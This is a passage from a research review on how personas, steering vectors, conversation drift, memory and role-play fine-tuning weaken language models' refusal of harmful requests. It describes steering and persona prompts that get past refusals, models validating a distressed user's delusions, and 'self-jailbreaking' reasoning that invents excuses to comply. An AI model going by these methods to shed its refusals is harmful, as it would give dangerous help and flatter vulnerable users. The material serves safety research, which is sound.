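Combined traits are a bigger problem for the formula. Li and colleagues' "Volatile Aggressor" is low in conscientiousness, low in agreeableness and high in neuroticism, so all three parts of its steering vector point towards refusal. "Calm Authority" reverses all three traits, so its vector is the exact opposite. By the formula, the Aggressor should make the model much safer and the Authority should make it much more dangerous, but their rates on Llama were nearly the same, at 70.8% and 69.3%.

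One possible reason is the length of the combined steering vector. The sum of the three trait vectors is about 2.2 times as long as a single trait vector, and adding a vector that long may stop a model from refusing, whatever its direction. Strong steering can also produce incoherent text that the judge labels unsafe. A control with random vectors of the same length would help separate these effects from the persona's influence.

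The account explains little in other models. In Qwen3.5-9B, all five traits point the same way relative to refusal as in Llama, yet steering towards high conscientiousness gave a rate of only 3.5%, below the 7.5% for low conscientiousness. The "Competitive Achiever", which combines high conscientiousness, high extraversion and low agreeableness, reached 44.5%, although none of those traits exceeded 5% on its own. In Gemma and the larger Qwen model, steering at the same strength had too little effect to test the account. Li and colleagues call the account specific to Llama and suggest checking each model separately.

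### Adding a compliant persona in the late layers

Zhong and Li investigated at which layers a persona interferes with refusal. They studied a persona they call "compliant" in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To find the persona's direction in the models' activations, they paired eight system prompts that call for full and direct answers, and eight that call for evasion, with 15 questions each. They kept about 200 good examples per side and took the difference between the two sides' average activations at the end of the prompt.

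They then added this vector at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful requests, and combined it with a second intervention. In some runs they added the refusal direction back at an earlier or later layer. In others they projected out the persona direction, which means subtracting from the activation whatever part of it lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

where v has length one. After this step the score along v is zero, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent.

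| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, with refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, with persona projected out at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, with persona projected out at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
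| Same, with persona projected out at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, with persona projected out at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, with a random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

After steering cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, at least one of two automated judges found 42.2% of its responses harmful. Zhong and Li classed the remaining 56.2% as "degenerate", meaning neither a refusal nor harmful, and typically incoherent or off-topic. This category probably also includes indirect refusals, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and 25.9% of the unsteered Qwen model's answers fell into it. On 50 harmless questions, both steered models gave coherent answers every time.

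Zhong and Li conclude that the model still identifies requests it should refuse, but that the persona blocks the refusal in the late layers. Adding the refusal direction before the persona had almost no effect, while adding it afterwards restored refusal partly on Llama and fully on Qwen.

### What the order of layers shows

Some of this pattern follows from the design of the experiment. The researchers added the persona at layer 20, so projecting it out at that layer removes it immediately, and a return to 96.8% is close to what one would expect if they had never added it. Projecting it out at layer 18 cannot help, because the persona is not added until layer 20.

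At layer 22, two layers after the persona went in, removing its direction still restored most of Llama's refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. At layer 24, removing the persona's direction restored only about half. This suggests that the persona's influence stays mostly on its own direction for a couple of layers, and that the layers in between gradually turn it into other changes that removing the direction does not undo.

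The failure of the early refusal signal is harder to interpret, because adding the refusal direction at layer 14 seems to have caused a problem of its own. When the researchers combined it with projecting out the persona at layer 22, Llama refused 31.9% of requests, compared with 85.9% with the projection alone. With the persona and the early refusal signal together, one safety classifier labeled 98.1% of Llama's answers unsafe, but a separate judge that scored them for usable harmful information gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The answers were therefore probably not dangerous instructions. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they base their argument on the projection results.

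They also argue that the persona cannot be cancelling refusal directly, since the cosine between the two directions is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. This argument is weak, as the toy example shows. The direct effect is the cosine multiplied by the strength of the push, and the researchers used an α of 3 on a vector that was itself longer than one, so a small negative cosine could still account for a good part of the drop. Llama recovered only partly after they added the refusal direction back, which is better evidence that something else is involved, though adding more of that direction might have restored more.

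The persona is also unusual because its prompts mention refusal directly. One prompt for its positive side forbids replacing an answer with "warnings, redirections, or refusals", and several on the negative side tell the model to refuse or withhold information. The resulting vector contrasts answering with not answering, so its effect of reducing refusal is not very surprising. This result is a less direct test of characters such as a villain or a careless friend, whose descriptions do not mention refusing. The vector's cosine with the direction that separates the default assistant from other roles was about 0.1 in both models, so it does not simply measure distance from the assistant character.

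The experiment shows that a change at layer 20 can be enough to stop these two models from refusing, even though the earlier layers have processed the request normally. It doesn't show whether a persona could also act at those earlier layers, because the researchers never introduced one there.

### What the model infers about the user

A study of a different kind of persona suggests that earlier layers do matter. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed the model's representation of the user rather than the model's own character. They steered Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, to respond as though the user were altruistic, selfish, law-abiding, power-seeking and so on. They tested it on 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to make the harm less obvious. About a tenth of the reworded requests in the full collection had become harmless, and the researchers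 used these as a control.

Without steering, the model was willing to answer 39% of the requests. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised this the most, to 52%, with the increase concentrated in the harmful requests. Steering worked best at layer 13, about a third of the way through the model, whereas Zhong and Li added their persona five-eighths of the way through.

To see what had changed, the researchers used Patchscopes, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another prompt to get the model to describe them. When they subtracted the selfish direction, the descriptions became more charitable. The model explained a request for misinformation as an interest in a "fictional study" that would make readers think critically, and a request for a way to make a loud noise as a craft project. It also gave a higher probability to "good" than to "bad" as a description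 of the user's motives, compared with a run in which the researchers added the selfish direction. So a persona may reduce refusal by changing how the model interprets the request, before any refusal has to be suppressed.

The same paper also contains evidence that the late layers play a role in refusal. Answers that the researchers read directly from the middle layers often contained harmful material that the complete model withheld. The two accounts are compatible, because a model could first interpret a request more or less generously and later turn that interpretation into a refusal or an answer. Different personas could affect different steps.

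Describing the user to the model in words had quite different results. The researchers put about 100 statements before each request, such as one saying that the writer values intellectual integrity. Of the four kinds of well-meaning user, only the curious one made the model significantly more likely to answer, and most of the antisocial ones made it less likely. Such prefixes also made it refuse harmless questions more often. The researchers suspect that the model is more likely to refuse people who advertise their own virtue, but the effect may also come from the unusual format, since few conversations begin with a hundred statements of any kind.

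Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the angle between a user persona's direction and the refusal direction predicted whether the persona would affect refusal. The selfish direction had a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal direction, and subtracting it reduced refusal, as predicted. But subtracting the refusal direction itself raised the response rate only from 39% to about 42%, although by the same geometry it should have worked slightly better than subtracting a selfish vector of equal length.

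How they built their vectors may explain part of this. They made each one from yes-or-no questions, and every vector in this comparison also encodes a tendency to answer "Yes". That shared tendency made even their refusal and compliance vectors similar, so it probably inflated the 0.88 too. They also built the refusal vector from rephrasings of a statement that the model declines to respond, not from harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested the same model using a direction built from actual requests, and removing it at every layer reduced refusal much more. The claim that a user's persona influences refusal more than the refusal direction does may therefore hold only for the vector built from rephrasings.

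### Whether prompted personas take the same route

Almost all of this evidence comes from steering, but most people give a model a persona in words. A prompted persona passes through every layer, starting with the first. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced this path by swapping activations between runs. They found that early layers turn the persona's words into a richer representation, and that attention in the middle layers, which moves information between tokens, uses it to shape the output. They tested reasoning, so their results don't show whether refusal depends on the same path.

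Li and colleagues compared the activations that prompting and steering produce in Llama, using three personas: low conscientiousness, high agreeableness and high neuroticism. A system prompt and a system prompt with examples produced similar activations, with average cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.92. A system prompt and steering towards the same trait produced less similar activations, with an average just over 0.5 overall and below 0.2 in layers 21 to 23. Steering also moved the activations three to five times as far from their normal values as prompting did.

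On this evidence, steering a model towards a trait differs from describing the trait in a prompt in more than strength. That would help explain why the same conscientious character refused when Li and colleagues created it with a prompt but complied when they created it by steering. However, they appear to have used a steering strength of 4 when comparing activations but 1 in the main safety tests on the same model. The higher strength may account for some of the distance between the methods.

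The late-layer result therefore cannot yet explain why a careless or villainous system prompt lowers refusal. Researchers could test this directly by setting the persona through the prompt alone, then projecting out the matching direction at one layer after another. If refusal returned only when they removed the direction in the late layers, prompted personas would probably act where Zhong and Li's vector does. If it returned only when they removed the direction in the early layers, the likelier cause would be the change in how the model reads the request.

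## How personas drift and carry over in long conversations

A chat model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its earlier answers and the user's latest message both affect the character it plays next. A model can therefore move away from the assistant character without anyone asking it to, and a model that starts out playing a villain can stop behaving like one. Researchers call any such move away from the starting character persona drift. Whether drift makes a model more or less safe depends largely on which character it started with.

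### A scale from the assistant to the ghost

*The Assistant Axis* treats the assistant as one character among many and offers a way to measure how far a model has drifted from it. The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt they asked the model the same 240 questions, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. An automated judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.

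They also averaged the activations of each model answering the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

v = d − m,

where d is the default average and m is the mean of the vectors for roles that the model played fully. The more an activation extends in the direction of v, the more the model resembles its usual self.

As a check, the researchers found the direction along which the role vectors differ most, leaving out the default assistant. This direction was similar to v, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits towards the other. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models, and the default assistant was close to one extreme. These characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, though a list with fewer fantastical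 beings might have given a different result.

Steering along the axis changed how fully the models took on a role. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. When they also steered it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further in that direction made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose.

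Other directions could probably serve as such a scale too. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of the assistant and its personas, builds a similar direction, v, but uses it only for measurement and doesn't claim that it is the model's only representation of the assistant. A change inside the model can move a reading on this scale simply because the direction of the change overlaps with v, so the researchers estimate that overlap and subtract it.

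### Conversations that move a model off the assistant

*Assistant Axis* studied drift by having three other language models play users and talk to each tested model for up to 15 turns. It ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed within the assistant's normal range in the coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it when the simulated user confided in them as in therapy or asked whether an AI can be conscious. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

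A reply's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, rather than on the slow slide that the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the reply would lie, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it would move from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the models close to the assistant persona. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice drew them away from it.

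The earlier conversation still matters because it affects what the user says next. In one example, a simulated user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher, and Qwen hedged at first. The user kept pressing and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen was far from the assistant end of the axis, and it told the user that they were a pioneer and were not losing touch with reality.

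### Position on the axis and harmful answers

The researchers next tested whether a model far from the assistant gives more harmful answers. They asked a model in one of the 275 roles an innocuous question, measured its position on the axis, and then sent a harmful request. Ten opening questions per role and 440 harmful requests made 1.21 million combinations. Position in the first reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second, with a strength of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Position therefore accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate.

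Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the result depended on the character. The angel and demon characters were similarly far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant role therefore seems to make harmful answers possible but not certain. The role instruction was still in the context when the model received the harmful request, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the model's position.

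Steering gives better evidence that the position itself matters. The researchers tested three models on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get past refusals. These prompts worked 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much rarer. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and outright refusals rose only slightly in some models. Steering away from the assistant made harmful answers a little more common.

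### Activation capping

Constant steering also changes replies that were already fine, so the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when a model falls too low on the axis. At a chosen layer it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v now has length one and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose that τ is 2.0 and the current projection h·v is 1.2. The difference is −0.8, which is less than zero, so the rule adds 0.8 of the direction v and raises the projection to exactly 2.0. If the projection is 2.5, the difference is positive, the minimum is zero, and the activation stays as it was. Despite its name, the method sets a floor.

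The researchers tried different floors and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best floor was the 25th percentile of the projections in a large sample of default and role-play answers. It had to apply at several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. With these settings, harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall overall on four benchmarks covering following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

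The 60% is a relative reduction. Given how often these prompts worked without capping, roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same tests they report, which tends to make results look better than they would on new prompts.

These prompts test deliberate attacks. The evidence that capping helps with gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user expressed growing attachment to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, which Llama endorsed. With capping, Llama treated the message as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages word for word, whereas a real person would have responded to the changed answers. The study also did not test frontier models or models that reason before answering.

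### Coding sessions of thousands of steps

Coding kept the models close to the assistant persona for 15 turns, but people now use coding agents for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with two such agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a session at some point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. An automated judge scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the assistant's usual manner. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

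On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. One model that said it had no preferences after the filler chose Python after the real work. The change often appeared by the first measurement and persisted after compaction, in which the program condenses a long history to save space. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the expected kind of answer restored the usual manner in nearly all models. Placebo exchanges suggest that the interruption may have mattered more than the reminder.

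These results are compatible with the stable coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, which measured activations while the model was helping with code. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after the coding was done. They also measured tone, length and obedience to formatting instructions, but not harmful answers. A model that says it likes Python has dropped one of the assistant's habits, but their results are not evidence that it has also become more willing to help with a crime.

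### How an assigned character fades

When the starting character is not the assistant, drift can make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and six from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe.

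The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions at each one. To test safety, they used XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests such as "How do I kill my neighbor?" with similarly worded harmless ones such as "How do I kill a python script?"

At the start of the dialogues, models playing characters answered more unsafe questions and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of the unsafe questions and came close to the models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, began to describe how to cause someone pain when there was no prior conversation, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

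Refusals of harmless questions rose too, but only in the interview dialogues. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but declined after 102 rounds. The growing caution in the interviews therefore made the models safer in some cases and less useful in others. In the dialogues about ordinary tasks, the models more often replied to sensitive questions with an explanation in the assistant's usual style.

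The characters also became less recognisable. Their knowledge, style and consistency declined, and the decline was greater when the user asked for ordinary help. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from default answers had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest lost some of it.

A common explanation for persona drift is that the persona description makes up less and less of the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) credits Kenneth Li and others with showing in 2024 that models can lose an assigned role within eight rounds. Li's team suggested that the model's attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows. In the experiments of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, so by the end the description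 was a tiny part of the text. All the dialogues fit within the models' context limits, so the description was always available.

### Why drift can go in either direction

*The Assistant Axis* measures the loss of the default assistant character, while *Persistent Personas?* measures the loss of an assigned one. A model that begins as the assistant can only drift away from that character, but one that begins as Lestat can drift back toward it, and ordinary requests seem to help it do so.

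One conversation in *The Assistant Axis* shows a model losing an assigned role in this way. The user told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen's position moved far from the assistant's as it supplied unethical information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, but ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough of these, Qwen was in the assistant's range again, and in half of the repeated runs it refused a request about a fake passport, though it had consistently complied with such requests before.

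The interview dialogues are harder to explain. The user kept asking the character about itself, which should have held the model in the role, yet the model still refused unsafe questions more often as the dialogue went on. The test questions were the same at every point, so they cannot explain the rise. The model may refuse more often because a sudden question about killing someone stands out after a hundred harmless exchanges.

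Neither study tested an assigned character in conversation with a lonely or distressed user, as happens on companion apps. The length of such a conversation might weaken the character while its emotional content keeps the model away from its usual assistant persona. Results from conversations about recipes and coding are a poor guide to how the model would behave here.

### A formula for when a conversation tips

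Two physicists at George Washington University claim they can calculate in advance when a model will turn from good answers to bad ones. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for a single attention head, the most basic unit of a language model. An attention head sets how much weight each earlier token gets. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extends the formula to whole models by approximation and tests it.

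They represent good content by a vector B, bad content by a vector D and each earlier item in the conversation by a vector Pᵢ. The model blends the earlier vectors into one, which they compare to a compass needle, and continues with B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with the needle. Each good answer joins the conversation and turns the needle further towards B. This would seem to make the next answer safer, but if B·D is larger than B·B, every good answer favours D slightly more than B. The output then tips after n* good tokens, where

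n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)],

rounded up, with zero as the minimum. T is a scaling constant. The sum measures the lead that the conversation so far gives to good answers, and the expression in square brackets measures how much of that lead each good token uses up.

The physicists illustrate this with a four-item conversation, A, C, C, A, where A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). If C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula with T = 1 gives 0.14, so the output tips after one good token. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3, so the output tips after four. Changing what comes earlier in a conversation can therefore make the output tip sooner or later.

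The evidence for the formula is thin. In the preprint, Johnson and Huo tested it on six old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. It predicted the right kind of outcome in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, only three more than if it had always predicted an immediate turn to bad content. Both disagreements between their token-level and sentence-level measures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the words resemble the bad answer but the sentence is good.

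The journal *Patterns* published the work in October 2026 in a version that included a seventh model. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 correct predictions in 21 test cases, while Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 correct predictions in 19 cases of tipping.

For persona drift, the bigger problem is that these models never had safety training, so they have no trained assistant character to lose. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* that the simplified model cannot represent safety training. Johnson replies that frontier systems share the same basic design and that the study included models with billions of parameters. The preprint's models were all much smaller, so his second point could apply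 only to a model added after the preprint.

The evidence from a modern chatbot is indirect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT-4o 60 risky prompts, 20 times each, and found harmful content in 53% of the answers. Johnson and Huo argue that features of these results, such as the differences between subjects, fit their formula. But they had no access to the model's internal vectors, so they could not use the formula to predict any of the answers.

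### Traces of a role in yes-or-no answers

A role can also leave traces in the text after its description is removed. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) tested whether even a string of yes-or-no answers could carry such traces. Radmard gave a model a persona that gives either dangerous or safe advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had answered some questions in that area, Radmard asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" or "No".

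Radmard then chose the questions on which the two personas differed most, paired each with the answer that one persona favoured more than the other did, and pasted the list into a new conversation with no persona description. Each answer is either yes or no, so a list of 20 can carry at most 20 bits of information, and none of it mentions medicine or money. On Mistral Small 24B, answers from the dangerous persona still made dangerous advice more probable than random answers to the same questions did, in all the areas tested. The effect was less consistent on Llama 3.1 8B.

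In the variation most relevant to what remains after a role ends, Radmard left the dangerous advice in the first conversation but removed the persona description before asking the nonsense questions. This reversed the effect on Mistral, and the resulting answers made later advice safer. He suggests that the model may have taken on a defensive character because nothing in the context explained the bad advice. If so, a villain's words can have opposite effects depending on whether the instruction to play the villain is still in the context.

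This is weak evidence about ordinary chats. Radmard selected the questions to make the effect as large as possible, and he measured the probabilities of prepared answers, not what the model would write. His post summarises a longer manuscript. The moderators of LessWrong, the forum where he submitted the post, rejected it under their quality rules for posts about AI. The experiment involved no training, so any effect of the answers lasts only while they are in the context.

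### Memory as a second source of character

Many AI agents keep notes and reread them later, so starting a new conversation does not clear everything from an old one. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such notes shape an agent's character, using a simulated social network of 50 agents that all ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. A separate run included an additional agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose results on a set of personality tests were far outside the range of the others.

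The researchers then made copies of agents that combined either an ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory or the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memory. Over 20 pairings, changing either part alone moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the agent that the part came from. Changing the memory moved an agent about six percentage points farther than changing the persona (p = 0.02).

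Memory narrowly outweighed the persona prompt on these tests. The two shares add up to more than 100%, probably because an authoritarian agent writes authoritarian notes, so the two effects overlap. All 20 pairings used the same authoritarian agent, and with a different character the persona prompt might have outweighed memory.

The effect looked stronger in the running simulation. Alisch and colleagues exchanged two agents' memories and restarted the simulation. Each agent behaved more like the other from its next turn, despite its own persona prompt. But the researchers had exchanged the recent conversation as well as the notes, so the notes alone may not have caused the change.

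The tests measured personality and social behaviour, so they don't show whether an agent with another agent's memory would refuse fewer harmful requests. They do suggest that testing an agent only when it is new could miss later changes in its character, because its notes change even though its weights and persona prompt may not. Deleting the notes should undo their effect, unless a developer has trained the model on them.

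## Fine-tuning on role-play, and training refusal to hold in any role

Developers of character chatbots often fine-tune a model to play a character instead of describing the character in a prompt, because this makes the character more convincing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, tried both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Describing the character in the system prompt raised the model's average role-play score from 19.6 to 21.5, while fine-tuning raised it to 27.3. The fine-tuning was meant only to teach the model to sound like a character, but it also lowered the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 98.5% to 74.8%.

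### Why harmless dialogue can weaken refusal

To fine-tune a model on a character, a developer collects pairs of a question x and an answer y in the character's voice. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t of the answer. The sum is small when the model finds every word of the character's answer likely. A typical pair might be a question about photosynthesis and a reply in the voice of Po, the excitable hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. Nothing in it is dangerous, yet training on thousands of such pairs can make a model less safe.

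Fine-tuning on role-play can weaken refusal partly because the character nearly always answers. If the data contains no refusals, training makes in-character answers more likely and does nothing to keep refusals likely. The weights that produce Po's voice also help to produce the assistant's refusals, so a change that improves the voice can disrupt the refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) summarises earlier studies that found this kind of damage after harmless fine-tuning and traced it to changes in the parts of a network that refusal depends on.

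The character may also have attitudes that suit a harmful answer. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model trained as Po justifies harmful actions in his playful tone. A villain's attitudes can come only from training on the villain, whereas fine-tuning on almost any text could cause missing refusals and disturbed weights. The two kinds of cause call for different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

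### Ninety-five characters

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama for each of the 95 English-language characters in RoleBench, a dataset of role-play answers to general questions and to questions about the character's life. The average refusal rate on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench fell by 23.7 percentage points.

The role-play score measures how closely the wording of a model's answers matches reference answers from RoleBench. The training answers come from the same dataset, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning RoleBench's phrasing rather than from better role-play.

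The researchers then chose ten characters for closer study: four mostly good, four mostly bad and two who are hard to classify. They trained three models on the same data for each character and measured refusal rates on AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell by 22 points for Llama, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B.

The differences between characters were larger still. After training, the model that played Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler, refused 94.0% of harmful requests, and the one that played Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The rate was 44.7% for Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and lowest, at 23.5%, for Freddy Krueger, the murderer who haunts dreams in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*.

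These rates may exaggerate how dangerous the villains are. GPT-4o, the judge, checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question, so a threat from Freddy Krueger with no usable instructions would not count as a refusal. This probably lowers the villains' refusal rates most, since they are the least inclined to apologise. The training answers were also at most 128 tokens long, which leaves little room for usable detail.

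### How much any fine-tuning would cost

Zhao and colleagues compared their role-play models with the original models before fine-tuning, so the measured loss includes any damage that fine-tuning of any kind would have done. A matched control would be the same model trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with answers in the assistant's plain voice. Without that control, the best evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from a different kind of data.

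Yong and Bach studied reasoning models whose developers had trained them further on mathematics, science, puzzles or code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Afterwards, they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests. This happened in nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In one family, s1.1, a thousand training examples were enough to cause the increase.

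The chains of thought show part of what went wrong. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model noted that this is a serious crime. It then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had not said so, and answered. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they found none of its usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the training data for s1.1. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20 to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The rest contained no such excuse, so the models had also become more compliant in general.

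The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them whether the same requests were safe, they answered correctly at least 95% of the time. At the end of a harmful request, s1.1-7B's activations lay far towards compliance, while those of the model it was trained from lay far towards refusal. Strengthening the direction for perceived harmfulness just after a self-jailbreaking sentence restored refusals.

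Harmless training with no character in it can evidently do more damage than Zhao and colleagues measured for role-play. But the two results aren't directly comparable. Reasoning training teaches a model to write long deliberations, in which it can generate justifications for complying with harmful requests, while the RoleBench models wrote short answers without deliberating. The studies also used different models and judges, and Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

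The differences between characters are better evidence that the role itself matters. All ten models went through the same training procedure, so if the procedure caused most of the loss in refusals, the Queen Catherine model should have scored close to the Freddy Krueger model. Instead, it scored 70 points higher. The Queen Catherine model lost only a few points, which is a rough estimate of how much fine-tuning weakens refusals when the character is harmless. That estimate may be too low, because playing a dutiful character may also protect refusals and so hide some of the damage from fine-tuning itself.

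Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the training data of s1.1-7B, and the model then refused over 95% of the time without losing its skill at reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar existing method, SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. With role-play data, it raised the average refusal rate by under 4 points on Llama and about 1 point on Qwen, but the rate fell by nearly 4 points on Gemma. Safety examples written in the assistant's voice may do little for a model that is learning to speak as other characters.

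### Characters on commercial platforms

Many commercial character services also run on fine-tuned models, which their operators train to stay in character and to speak with fewer restrictions. Wei, Zhang and Tyson audited 16 of these services in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The services ranged from character.ai and JanitorAI, each with over 100 million visits a month, to Botify AI, with about half a million.

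On each platform, the researchers selected the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing. They put 5,000 of the harder questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark with 16 categories of harm, to each group, with 50 questions per character, for a total of 160,000 across all the platforms. Every question began a new chat, so the results don't include drift over a long conversation. An automated judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 and above as unsafe.

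The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for a group of popular general-purpose models. Safety also varied between characters on the same platform, and correlated with a character's personality, occupation, age, gender, appearance and relationship to the user in the story. A classifier using such features could identify the less safe characters with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

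The 47-point gap doesn't measure the effect of role-play fine-tuning, because the platforms also differ from the comparison models in underlying model, persona prompts, filters and operator policies. An outside audit cannot separate these. Some operators loosen the limits on purpose, so Wei and colleagues did not count adult content against characters labelled as producing it, which changed the results little. They also asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes. This gave each character two chances to produce something unsafe.

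Wei and colleagues add that fiction needs some unpleasant characters, and that an unsafe answer in a story is not always bad. Their 16 categories include toxic language as well as fraud and dangerous information, so the total includes both a villain's insults and advice that someone could act on. Even so, a 65% rate on a platform would be a concern unless the vast majority of the unsafe answers were harmless insults.

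### Slowing the training down where it hurts

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It trains on all of a character's dialogue but keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the examples that seem most likely to damage safety.

To find those examples, SaRFT runs the original model with two system prompts. One describes the character. The other adds instructions to disregard moral and legal limits. For each training pair, the method computes

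s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

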